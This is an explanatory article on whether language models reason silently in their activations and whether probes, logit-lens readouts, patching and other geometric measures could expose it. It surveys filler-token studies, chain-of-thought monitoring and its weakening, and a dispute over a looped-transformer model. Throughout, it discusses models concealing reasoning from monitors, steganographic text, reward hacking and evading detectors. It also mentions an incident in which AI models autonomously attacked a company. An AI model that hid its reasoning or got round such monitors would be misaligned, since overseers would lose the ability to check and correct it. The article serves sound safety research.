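# Can AI models hide reasoning in their internal representations, and could geometric measurement expose it?

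## What it means to hide reasoning, and what geometry can measure

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one short piece at a time, doing a great deal of arithmetic on long lists of numbers before each piece. People who supervise such a model mostly see the text. They read its answers, log what it does with software tools, and, with many recent models, read the reasoning it writes out before answering. Judging a model from its text and actions alone is called output-level monitoring.

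The lists of numbers are much harder to read than the text, although whoever runs the model can record all of them. How much reasoning can a model do in these numbers without any of it showing in the text? If some does stay out of the text, can an observer find it from the lists' geometry, meaning which lists lie close together, which way they point, or how a sequence of them bends? Both answers depend on how information moves through the network.

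### From text to numbers and back

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one. A vector is a list of numbers, often thousands of them. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which fetch information from the vectors of the current and earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on one token's vector at a time. Both compute updates and add them to the token's vector. Suppose a vector had only four entries and began as (2, 0, 1, 0). If an attention head adds (0, 3, 0, 0) and the feed-forward network adds (−1, 0, 0, 1), the next layer receives (1, 3, 1, 1).

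This running total is called the residual stream. The usual source for the idea is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), from the AI company Anthropic. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the stream after any layer equals the starting vector plus every update so far, and that the components have no other channel between them. Whatever one part of the network passes to another therefore has to appear in these vectors, so researchers can look for it there. The list of numbers at one layer for one token is called an activation (many papers say "hidden state").

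After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. One run through the network is called a forward pass. The program then picks a single token, adds it to the text, and starts the next pass.

Very little of the final vector gets through this step. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a token carries about 15 bits, enough to choose among some 33,000 alternatives. A vector of 2,560 entries at 16 bits each takes up 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much, but this storage size overstates what the vector usefully holds. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more careful formula, which multiplies the number of entries that effectively vary independently by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable values in each. With 100 such entries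 and four distinguishable values apiece, the vector would hold 200 bits, about thirteen times what the token carries. The vector therefore holds more than the token even under fairly pessimistic assumptions, but the factor of 2,700 does not measure hidden thought.

When a model outputs a token, only the chosen word remains in the text, even if the vector represented several plausible next steps. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) says decoding discards the rest, which is a little too strong for the network as a whole. Each attention head reads from the residual streams of earlier positions, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, so later computation can still use numbers that never became text. However, this information only moves from lower layers to higher ones. A head in layer 20 can read what layer 19 wrote at an earlier token, but nothing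 in layer 3 can. Information from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model outputs it as a token and then takes that token as input.

This limits how many consecutive steps a model can take without producing readable text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), which builds on work at Google DeepMind, measures this limit as roughly the length of the longest path through the computation that passes through no readable text. In a standard transformer, that length is proportional to the number of layers. The paper finds that it has grown slowly in recent years across models with public weights, and that designs which feed vectors back into the network alongside or in place of tokens could increase it substantially. Concerns of this kind arose in 2026 over GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. The limit applies only to sequential steps,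 so it doesn't restrict how much a wide network can compute in parallel at each step.

### Why people read the chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. It helps the model work around the ceiling on depth, because the model can write down an intermediate result, read it back in at the first layer, and work on it with all its layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. They describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory and argue that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps in a transformer must pass through the written text at some point. They also argue that people can by default understand this text, because models learn to write by imitating human language.

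They propose taking advantage of this while it lasts. An automated monitor reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious, so the developer can block the action or investigate it. This had already worked in research settings, where models often wrote down their intention, in phrases like "Let's hack", before exploiting a flaw in their reward or manipulating data.

How far one can trust such a monitor depends on why the model writes its reasoning out. Korbak and colleagues distinguish necessity from propensity. If a model cannot do a task without writing, the text must contain some of the reasoning it uses. On an easier task, the model may merely tend to write its reasoning out, and training can change that tendency. Even when the model has to write, they warn, its chain of thought can look benign if the malign part of the reasoning fits inside the activations. They also leave open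 whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

Later work supports the view that chain-of-thought monitoring is useful but fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform monitors that see only actions, and that longer chains are typically easier to monitor. However, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) used two admittedly imperfect proxies and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models before release and found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated.

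Korbak and colleagues suggested using several layers of monitoring, ideally ones that fail in different cases. A detector that reads activations is an obvious candidate because it does not rely on the model writing anything down.

### Three things that "hiding" can mean

*Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy on the forum LessWrong, notes that safety researchers misunderstand each other when they discuss hidden reasoning. One person means long chains of vectors, while another means a private language in the written text. Three meanings are enough for this section.

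A model that answers "42" when someone asks for 17 + 25 has done an addition without writing out any of the steps. Unwritten reasoning like this is computation that affects the answer but leaves no readable trace in the text. It doesn't have to be concealed on purpose, and usually it isn't. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) treats silent reasoning as a desirable feature because it takes less computation and produces answers faster.

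The text may also contain disguised reasoning. In steganography, ordinary-looking words hold a second message. For example, a model could record a yes or a no in its choice between two synonyms. The LessWrong taxonomy also includes chains of thought that drift into compressed or mixed language until a monitor can no longer follow them. In all these cases, the information is in the text, and a better reader might recover it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats missing information as a more acute problem than illegible text or a monitor's mistakes, because no reader can recover what the text lacks.

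Finally, a model may conceal reasoning, which means withholding it from an observer because the observer would object to it. The model can leave the reasoning out or disguise it, as in the cases above, and concealment differs from those cases only in its motive. Attributing a motive to a program requires a behavioural test. A reasonable one is whether the reasoning appears in the text when nothing in the input suggests a monitor, and drops out when something does. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little ability to control what their chains of thought contain, which was evidence against deliberate concealment at that time. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can both increase that ability.

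The cases below concern unwritten reasoning and concealed reasoning. Disguised text is mainly a problem for people who study text.

### Measuring shape

An activation made of 2,560 numbers can be treated as a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions, just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper. A model's activations on many inputs form a cloud of such points. Representation geometry covers anything that can be measured about them, including the distance between two points, the angle between two directions, whether a flat boundary separates one group from another, and how many dimensions the cloud fills. Activations also form a path, called a trajectory, from layer to layer or from one token to the next at a fixed layer. The trajectory's curvature measures how sharply it turns.

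Counting dimensions is less simple than it sounds. A pancake has three dimensions, strictly speaking, but two of them account for nearly all its extent. The participation ratio deals with this by taking account of how much the cloud spreads in each direction. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) sets out the steps. Collect the activations, subtract their average, and find the variance along each of the cloud's own perpendicular axes (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). Then

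participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

A cloud in four dimensions with variances 4, 4, 0 and 0 has a total variance of 8. The square of that total is 64, and the squares of the variances sum to 16 + 16 = 32, so the ratio is 64/32 = 2. A cloud with variances 7, 1, 0 and 0 has the same total, but the squares sum to 49 + 1 = 50, so the ratio is 64/50 = 1.28. Both clouds extend in two directions, but the second is so elongated that its ratio is close to 1, the value for a line.

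*Intention Collapse* (2026) computes the participation ratio at each layer from activations just before a model begins its output, and interprets a higher value as a less constrained internal state. That may be right, but the ratio does not establish what the extra dimensions contain. It also depends on the sample, since a hundred activations can never give a value above 99, however large the space. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) compares the ratio with estimates of intrinsic dimension, which count only the directions in which one can move while staying inside the cloud of activations. A curved line, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of one however much it winds. Intrinsic dimension should never exceed the number of flat dimensions the cloud spans, but the participation ratio, used as an estimate of that number, came out lower than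 the intrinsic dimension. The paper reports the ratio's values without trying to interpret them.

A clean geometric picture can also be a sign that something has gone wrong in training. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared training runs of transformers whose vectors had 768 entries. In the successful runs, the vectors for the vocabulary filled about 98 to 107 dimensions, averaged over the first five layers. The failed runs averaged 30 to 46, and two of them fell to 2.2 and 1.1 at one layer. Yet every failed run scored as more legible than every successful one, because a representation with less variety is easier to predict.

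The other main tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one property in the activations. If activations had only two entries, each could be plotted as a point on paper, red if the model was giving a false answer and blue if it was giving a true one. If the red points gathered at the upper right and the blue points at the lower left, a straight line could separate them. Training the probe means finding the best position for that line. The probe then scores a new point by which side of the line it falls on and how far away it is. With thousands of entries, the line becomes a flat boundary in a higher-dimensional space. In either case, computing the score is mostly a matter of multiplying each entry by a learned weight and adding up the results.

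Researchers often grade such a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *In Machina N400* (2025) trained a probe at each layer of a small model, Phi-2, to tell sentences with plausible endings from ones whose endings don't make sense. The probes reliably beat chance only from layer 18 to layer 30, and their AUROC peaked at 0.723 at layer 22.

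A probe can score well without detecting the property it was trained to find. If three points on paper do not lie on one line, a straight line can separate the red points from the blue however they are coloured. The same generally holds for 2,561 points in 2,560 dimensions. A probe can therefore fit its training examples perfectly and have learned nothing, so only its score on fresh examples counts. Even that score can mislead if the groups differ in some other way. If the false answers in the experiment were also longer, the probe may have detected length. A property like this, which varies with the one being sought and can produce the signal by itself, is called a confound. If a probe scores well on fresh examples and confounds have been ruled out, the result shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

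### What a geometric detector needs

A geometric measurement can expose hidden reasoning only if four claims are true. Each claim needs separate evidence, and each case below is judged against all four.

1. The computation happens. The model works something out that affects its answer and does not appear in the text. The best evidence comes from intervening: change the relevant activations and see whether the answer changes.
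2. It leaves a measurable shape. Some distance, direction, curvature or dimension differs when the computation takes place, by enough for an instrument to pick up on inputs it has not met before.
3. The shape is specific to concealment. Models do harmless unwritten reasoning all the time, so a detector that responds to mental arithmetic, hard questions or long answers will raise the alarm constantly.
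4. It survives in a model under pressure to lose it. Training that penalises a model whenever the detector fires might remove the concealment, or it might remove only the shape.

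## Filler tokens: better answers after meaningless text

One way to look for unwritten reasoning is to put meaningless text, which researchers call filler tokens, before a model's answer and test whether the answer improves. For example, a prompt might ask for 4,317 × 2,086, continue with a hundred tokens of animal names ("cat dog bear wolf lion" and so on), and then make the model answer immediately. The names are the same for every question, so they contain no information about this one. If the model multiplies better with the names than without them, a natural explanation is that it did some of the work at those extra positions.

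A transformer could use filler tokens to improve its answer because attention heads at the filler positions can read parts of the question, and the position that produces the answer can then read the results computed there. A hundred filler tokens give the model a hundred more positions to compute at in parallel, but they don't raise the limit on consecutive steps, because the filler text is fixed and so can't carry results back to the first layer.

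### From special training to none

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use fillers in this way. They trained a small four-layer model on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model sees a list of short digit strings and decides whether it contains three strings whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, the one-digit strings 2, 3 and 5 qualify because they add up to 10. The puzzle splits easily into parallel parts, because one dot can handle one pair of strings and a later layer can check whether a third string completes the pair. On lists of 12 strings, the model scored 100% with dots and 66% without.

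However, the dots helped only when the model's training included written solutions that split the puzzle into independent pairs. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, the dots didn't help, and training on solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones generally failed too. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from fillers on standard benchmarks. Fillers are also limited in theory, because some problems, such as working out whether two points in a network are connected, probably need more consecutive steps as the input grows, and fillers don't add such steps.

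Later models did not need the special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer 907 mostly easy competition problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them with no filler and 51% with the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. Repeating the problem five times worked equally well. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, so the ability existed for some time before anyone noticed it. The gain from filler is modest compared with the gain from written reasoning. With 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved about 91% of the same problems.

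### Thirteen models and seventeen fillers

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 frontier models. They used three tasks:

- multiplying two four-digit numbers;
- evaluating nested arithmetic with five to seven operations, in the style of ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2;
- counting how many distinct variables a short piece of code assigns a value to.

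Each task had 1,000 problems. The prompt usually began with ten solved examples, each with a question, the filler and the correct answer. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers started the model's response with "Answer:" to keep it from reasoning in text first. They tried 17 fillers, including the Fibonacci numbers, the digits of pi, US states, lorem ipsum, the word "pause" repeated, and random tokens.

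Most of the models solved nearly all the variable-counting problems without help, so the comparison across models covers only the other two tasks. The filler in this comparison is a count from 1 to 100.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
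| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

With 1,000 problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Gains of ten points are therefore well beyond chance, while GLM-5's changes could easily be noise. Baherwani and colleagues put the largest improvement at 13 percentage points. With counting as the filler, the largest gain they could measure cleanly was Opus 4.5's 11.2 points on arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points, but its provider doesn't let users write the start of the answer, and the model often reasoned in text anyway. The researchers discarded those attempts, which probably left the easier problems.

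Some results from Opus 4.5 suggest that the extra computation is what helps. Nearly every filler improved its scores, and none lowered them. Repeating "pause" after the question raised its multiplication score by 8.9 points, but putting the same text before the question raised it by only 1.6. This difference would be expected if the model works on the problem at the filler positions, because a token can't use information from text that comes after it, so filler placed before the question can't use the question. Deleting the sentence that told the model what the filler was for made no difference.

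In other models, the effect depended much more on the choice of filler and the prompt. Random numbers and the digits of pi made Qwen3-235B worse at multiplication when the prompt had no solved examples, but better when it had ten. The larger Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication without filler and close to zero after lists of animals, fruits or colours, because it abandoned the short answer format and produced long outputs. Filler can also help or hurt by changing how a model behaves, without providing room for extra reasoning. A change in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself establish the first of the four claims, that the hidden computation happens.

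### A second task alongside the first

Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler helps a model pursue a second goal. They added a rule to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Under this rule, the model had to multiply as usual but output "N/A" instead of the product x whenever x met an arithmetic condition. The easiest condition was that x is odd. The next was that x leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and the hardest was that 4x leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7.

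When the product was odd, Opus 4.5 correctly output "N/A" 33.5% of the time without filler and 44.5% with it. Its accuracy on the remaining multiplications was the same as in the ordinary test. On the two harder conditions, its rate of correct "N/A" answers rose from 8.7% to 10.0% and from 0.3% to 1.2%, but the researchers don't consider these gains significant. Qwen3-235B rose from 0% to 98.8% on the easiest condition, but its accuracy on the other problems fell from 69.4% to 52.1%. The researchers suspect that it learned a shortcut at the expense of the multiplication.

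The clean result for Opus 4.5 is therefore an 11-point gain on one condition, and that condition is easier than it looks. A product is odd only when both factors are odd, so the model can tell whether it is odd from the last digit of each factor, without finishing the multiplication. The filler seems to have helped the model apply two instructions at once.

The test is also very different from concealment. The model followed a rule the researchers had written, and anyone could see the "N/A". Only the intermediate step was hidden. Baherwani and colleagues say they do not claim that fillers would get past a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour.

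### Inside Qwen3-235B

Qwen3-235B's weights are public, so researchers can inspect its activations. Baherwani and colleagues studied the model on variable counting, where a list of animals as filler improves its answers a lot and the Fibonacci numbers improve them only a little. What does the list of animals add to the activations that the Fibonacci numbers don't?

They first used activation patching, which tests whether particular activations affect the output. As Huang and Chang (2025) describe in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, researchers run the model on a source input and record its activations at some layer. They then run it on a second input and replace some of the activations at that layer with the recorded ones, and the remaining layers compute the output. If the output moves towards the source input's output, the replaced activations influence the answer.

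Here the source run had animals as filler and the second run had Fibonacci numbers. The researchers replaced the activations of the whole filler, one layer at a time, and measured

recovery = (accuracy with the patch − accuracy with Fibonacci) / (accuracy with animals − accuracy with Fibonacci)

If the model scored 50% with Fibonacci numbers, 60% with animals and 58% with the patch, the recovery would be 8/10, or 0.8. At the reported layers from 0 to 30, recovery was above 0.9. It then fell to 0.54 at layer 50 and to slightly below zero from layer 70 onwards. Patching a single filler position did not help, so the effect is spread over the whole list.

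Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in early layers, but the high recovery from patching those layers is weak evidence for this. Overwriting every filler activation at layer 0 is almost the same as swapping the filler text, so it should recover nearly the whole gap whatever the mechanism. The later decline is more informative. If a patch at layer 30 still works and a patch at layer 70 doesn't, the answer position probably takes in the information it uses from the filler somewhere between those layers. The researchers add that the early activations might steer later computation without containing any of the solution.

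They also trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from the average activation across the filler. Guessing would score 20%. At layer 15 the probes scored 59.3% after animal filler and 50.0% after Fibonacci filler, and at layer 75 they scored 70.0% and 54.7%. The accuracies are all multiples of 1/150, which suggests a small test set, but the animal probes stayed ahead at every layer reported from 15 onwards. This is evidence for the second claim, that the computation leaves a measurable shape, because the probes separate the answers better after the more helpful filler.

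On multiplication with no solved examples, counting as filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Baherwani and colleagues then blocked the filler positions from fetching anything that came before them, including the question, and accuracy was still 60.7%. The model can't have worked on the problem at positions that had no access to it, so at least some of the gains from filler are not hidden reasoning about the question. The researchers suggest that the filler may instead have shifted where the answer position directs its attention, or that the change in position mattered. They ran this test on multiplication and the probes on variable counting, so the two results don't contradict each other.

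### A readable answer may not be a used one

Researchers call information decodable if a probe can recover it. The model may not use that information, however. One possible reason, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, is that later layers never use it.

Huang and Chang found that, in a small vision model that counts shapes in an image, how well a probe could read the total from activations didn't show whether those activations affected the model's answer. In the last layers, probes could read the total from the image patches that contained shapes with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations had no effect on the model's count. In the middle layers, probes read the total poorly from the same patches, but moving one shape's activation from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the model's answer from one to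 two.

Language models show the same gap. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a model had given the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one from the final layer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate of guessing. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B. They split the activations into features, which are directions that a separate tool learns to pick out. Only about 12% of the features with the most weight in the probe were also among those that the model's output was most sensitive to. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, while removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%.

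The probes on Qwen3-235B may have detected information that the model didn't use. The patching experiment doesn't rule this out, because it replaced everything in the filler at once. A better test would keep the filler the same and swap only what the model had computed there.

### Swapping the hidden values

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, did roughly this with two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Their questions have known intermediate steps. One kind asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, so the model has to find 74 and 6 before it can reach 80. Another kind gives a short system of equations. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these from 31% to 61%.

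The researchers read the activations with the logit lens, which applies the network's final conversion into token scores to an activation from an earlier layer. Geometrically, this measures how far the activation points in the direction of each token in the vocabulary. In the atomic-number questions, the first number appeared at early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, the two numbers were still present but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

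They then used a simpler task, with one fact and one given number, and took 500 pairs of questions that shared the given number but needed different facts. They ran both questions in each pair with the same 100 dots, then moved the dots' KV cache (the stored data that later tokens fetch from them) from one run into the other. In the altered run, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model gave that answer 13% of the time.

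In the test with two facts, replacing only the 12 filler positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of replacing the whole filler, while replacing the other 41 had little effect. This is much stronger evidence for the first claim than a rise in accuracy, because it shows that specific hidden values push the model towards specific answers. The low rate of complete swaps suggests that the model also reaches its answer in other ways.

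Brauer and colleagues could recover these values without knowing them in advance. They gave a second language model a list of the 50 tokens that stood out most across the filler, without the question. On problems that the first model had answered correctly, the better of two such judges identified the hidden values 82–94% of the time. The judge inferred some of them from context. For the atomic-number questions on DeepSeek V3, success fell from 82% to 36% when the list contained only numbers, because the judge had also been relying on element names.

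This method succeeds partly because "74" is a token and atomic numbers are easy to recognise. An intention to deceive might not correspond to any one word, and the logit lens can't detect computation that doesn't map onto tokens in the model's vocabulary. The method also doesn't support the third claim, that the shape is specific to concealment, because a harmless sum could look identical to one that a model was hiding from its supervisors.

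No one trained these models to defeat the readout either, so the fourth claim remains untested here. Brauer and colleagues leave open whether their method would work on a model that had learned to evade it by spreading out its computation.

Training a model to use filler has proved difficult. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-235B, rewarding it for correct products after filler. It became better at multiplication, but filler made little difference. On 10,000 test problems, it scored 73.6% with filler and 73.2% without. Training it to imitate filler sequences from Opus 4.5 didn't work either, which makes sense because the tokens don't contain whatever Opus 4.5 computed. Reasoning disguised in text is also hard to teach. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, found that models readily learn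 to hide a message in ordinary-looking text but rarely learn to use that text for hidden reasoning, unless the visible task leaves them many arbitrary choices.

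## GPT-6 Astra and the growth of reasoning without written steps

Filler tokens give a model more positions to compute at in parallel, but no more sequential steps. Recurrent depth does add sequential steps, because a model with this design, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it outputs a token. In September 2026, press reports said that OpenAI had used this design in GPT-6 Astra, which it released that month. Researchers then argued publicly about how much of the model's reasoning people would still be able to read.

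### Running the same layers again

Suppose a hypothetical model has 60 layers. In an ordinary transformer, each token's vector would pass through every layer once, for 60 layer steps before the model picked the next token. Now suppose that layers 21 to 40 form a block that runs four times. The vector passes through layers 1 to 20 and enters the block. The output of layer 40 returns to layer 21 until the block has run four times, then continues to layer 41. That makes 20 + (4 × 20) + 20 = 120 layer steps per token, although the model stores weights for only 60 layers.

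In the looped model, a result from layer 40 returns to layer 21 as a complete vector without first becoming a token, so nothing appears in the text. According to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, researchers sometimes call such vectors "neuralese" because the model can keep working with them but people can't read them.

A looped model still has a limit on consecutive steps. After 120 steps the invented model has to output a token, as an ordinary 120-layer model would, and a problem that needs more steps still requires a chain of thought. But a developer can raise the limit without adding layers. If the block ran 50 times instead of four, the model would take 40 + (50 × 20) = 1,040 steps per token.

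Developers have a commercial reason to try this. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power. Each extra pass through the loop takes as much arithmetic as 20 separate layers would, so the saving has to come from getting the same quality out of a smaller model.

### The dispute over Astra

Amir Efrati of the technology outlet The Information broke the story on 1 September, two days before the release, relying on a person with knowledge of Astra's development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra is hard to monitor*, quotes him as saying that the loss of visible reasoning wasn't necessarily a significant issue in Astra itself. The concern was that other developers might take the technique much further.

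Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). He worried most about what would come after Astra, because he thought the natural progression was to scale up the looping until a model did nearly all its reasoning in vectors. He had also helped to investigate an incident in July in which OpenAI models, acting autonomously, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, objected that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively.

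Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on 2 September that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应"AI推理不透明"争议* (2026) explains that this depth is the number of levels of computation that must run one after another between input and output. If GPT-4 were the invented 60-layer model, Astra could have at most 120 steps per token.

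This calmed several critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad if true, and now called the clarification great news. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he thought a slide towards large numbers of loops would be very dangerous. Pachocki's bound rules out extreme looping, but it doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it only limits Astra's depth relative to GPT-4, a 2023 model whose number of layers OpenAI never published.

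The two camps had less to disagree about than their tone suggested. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that Pachocki and researchers from Redwood both co-wrote the 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring. That paper asked developers to test how monitorable their models are and publish the results.

OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, has more control over its own chain of thought, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI measured monitorability by giving a monitor only the inputs and the chain of thought and counting how much misbehaviour it caught. Mowshowitz attributes the decline in cases where nobody is pushing the model to avoid detection mainly to Astra using fewer reasoning tokens, which leaves less to read. Tomek Korbak, the position paper's lead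 author, who was then at OpenAI, added that monitors reading both the reasoning and the actions still worked reliably.

OpenAI's statements suggest that it didn't set out to reduce the model's written reasoning. It called preserving chain-of-thought monitorability a core goal of its research, and Korbak attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence. He ruled out both the architecture and any direct training pressure on the chain of thought as causes. Some reports suggested that OpenAI had deliberately limited what people could see in order to improve the model, but TNW wrote on 5 September that the company hadn't confirmed this.

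Four days after his first reply, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, conceded that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line around the reasoning they want to leave alone.
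- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

The list does not include recurrent depth. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers had said that the company limited its use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible, which comes close to confirming the design. Pachocki also promised more details of the architecture. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer, citing The Information. OpenAI has confirmed the decline in monitorability and a rough bound on depth, but outsiders do not know how many layers Astra loops or how many passes it makes through them.

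The decline also weakens some of the evidence about Astra's alignment. OpenAI reported in the system card that Astra is better aligned than Sol and received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. Mowshowitz objects that part of OpenAI's case rests on reading Astra's chain of thought, which is weaker evidence if the chain of thought reveals less. OpenAI revised the alignment section on 9 September and now tells readers to consider the limits of its monitoring when interpreting the absence of observed failures.

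### Forty minutes without written steps

In one test, Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong maths-contest student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results AISI published on 2 December. No model AISI had tested earlier could solve problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes.

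The minutes describe the problems and have nothing to do with how long the model runs. Somebody first has to estimate how long each problem would take a strong student. Researchers call the resulting score a time horizon. They usually compute one by comparing a model's success rate with the estimated times and fitting a curve that falls as the problems get longer. The horizon is the length at which the model solves half of them. A common curve is

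chance of solving = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the estimated time for the problem, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. Take an invented case with h = 40 minutes and b = 1. The model solves 80% of ten-minute problems, 50% of 40-minute problems and 20% of 160-minute problems. On a curve like this, a model with a 40-minute horizon still fails one ten-minute problem in five.

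The figure also doesn't mean that Astra fits 40 minutes of human thought into its activations, because a student spends much of that time on writing, checking and slow arithmetic, and a model may recall in one step a theorem that the student has to derive. The comparison between models is more useful than the number of minutes, because errors in the estimated times affect every model that took the same problems and so can't easily explain a nearly sevenfold gap.

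Contamination could explain this result. If Astra's training data included some of the problems and their answers, Astra could repeat an answer from memory, which would look the same as silent reasoning. AISI raised this possibility in September, when the system card included its earlier estimate for Astra of about 30 minutes, and noted that it had had little time for testing. Outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement because, as Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI doesn't offer the public a setting that turns off Astra's written reasoning.

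Even with these doubts, the effect is much larger than any gain from filler. It supports the first of the four claims, that a model can do substantial work that never appears in the text. The evidence is only behavioural, and nobody outside OpenAI has changed Astra's activations to see whether its answers change. It also concerns unwritten reasoning rather than hidden reasoning, since the testers had forbidden written working and the model had nothing to conceal.

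### What makes models better at it

If looping caused the jump, developers could avoid further jumps by not looping, but if general progress caused it, they would have to give up some of that progress. OpenAI's November 2026 study found evidence for both causes. Models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model (the model after pretraining) has lower perplexity, and some architecture changes also help.

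Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens, take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and compute

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. Language model developers have always tried to lower perplexity, so the finding ties silent reasoning to a very basic kind of progress.

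A plausible reason for the link is that human writing often skips intermediate steps. A textbook may go straight from an equation to its solution, and a model can predict that solution better if it can work it out within one forward pass. draganover collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to reason better without writing out steps, and calls on all frontier developers to publish how the two are related in their own models. The evidence is mostly correlational. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger, with more layers and more training data, and any of these might improve the ability directly.

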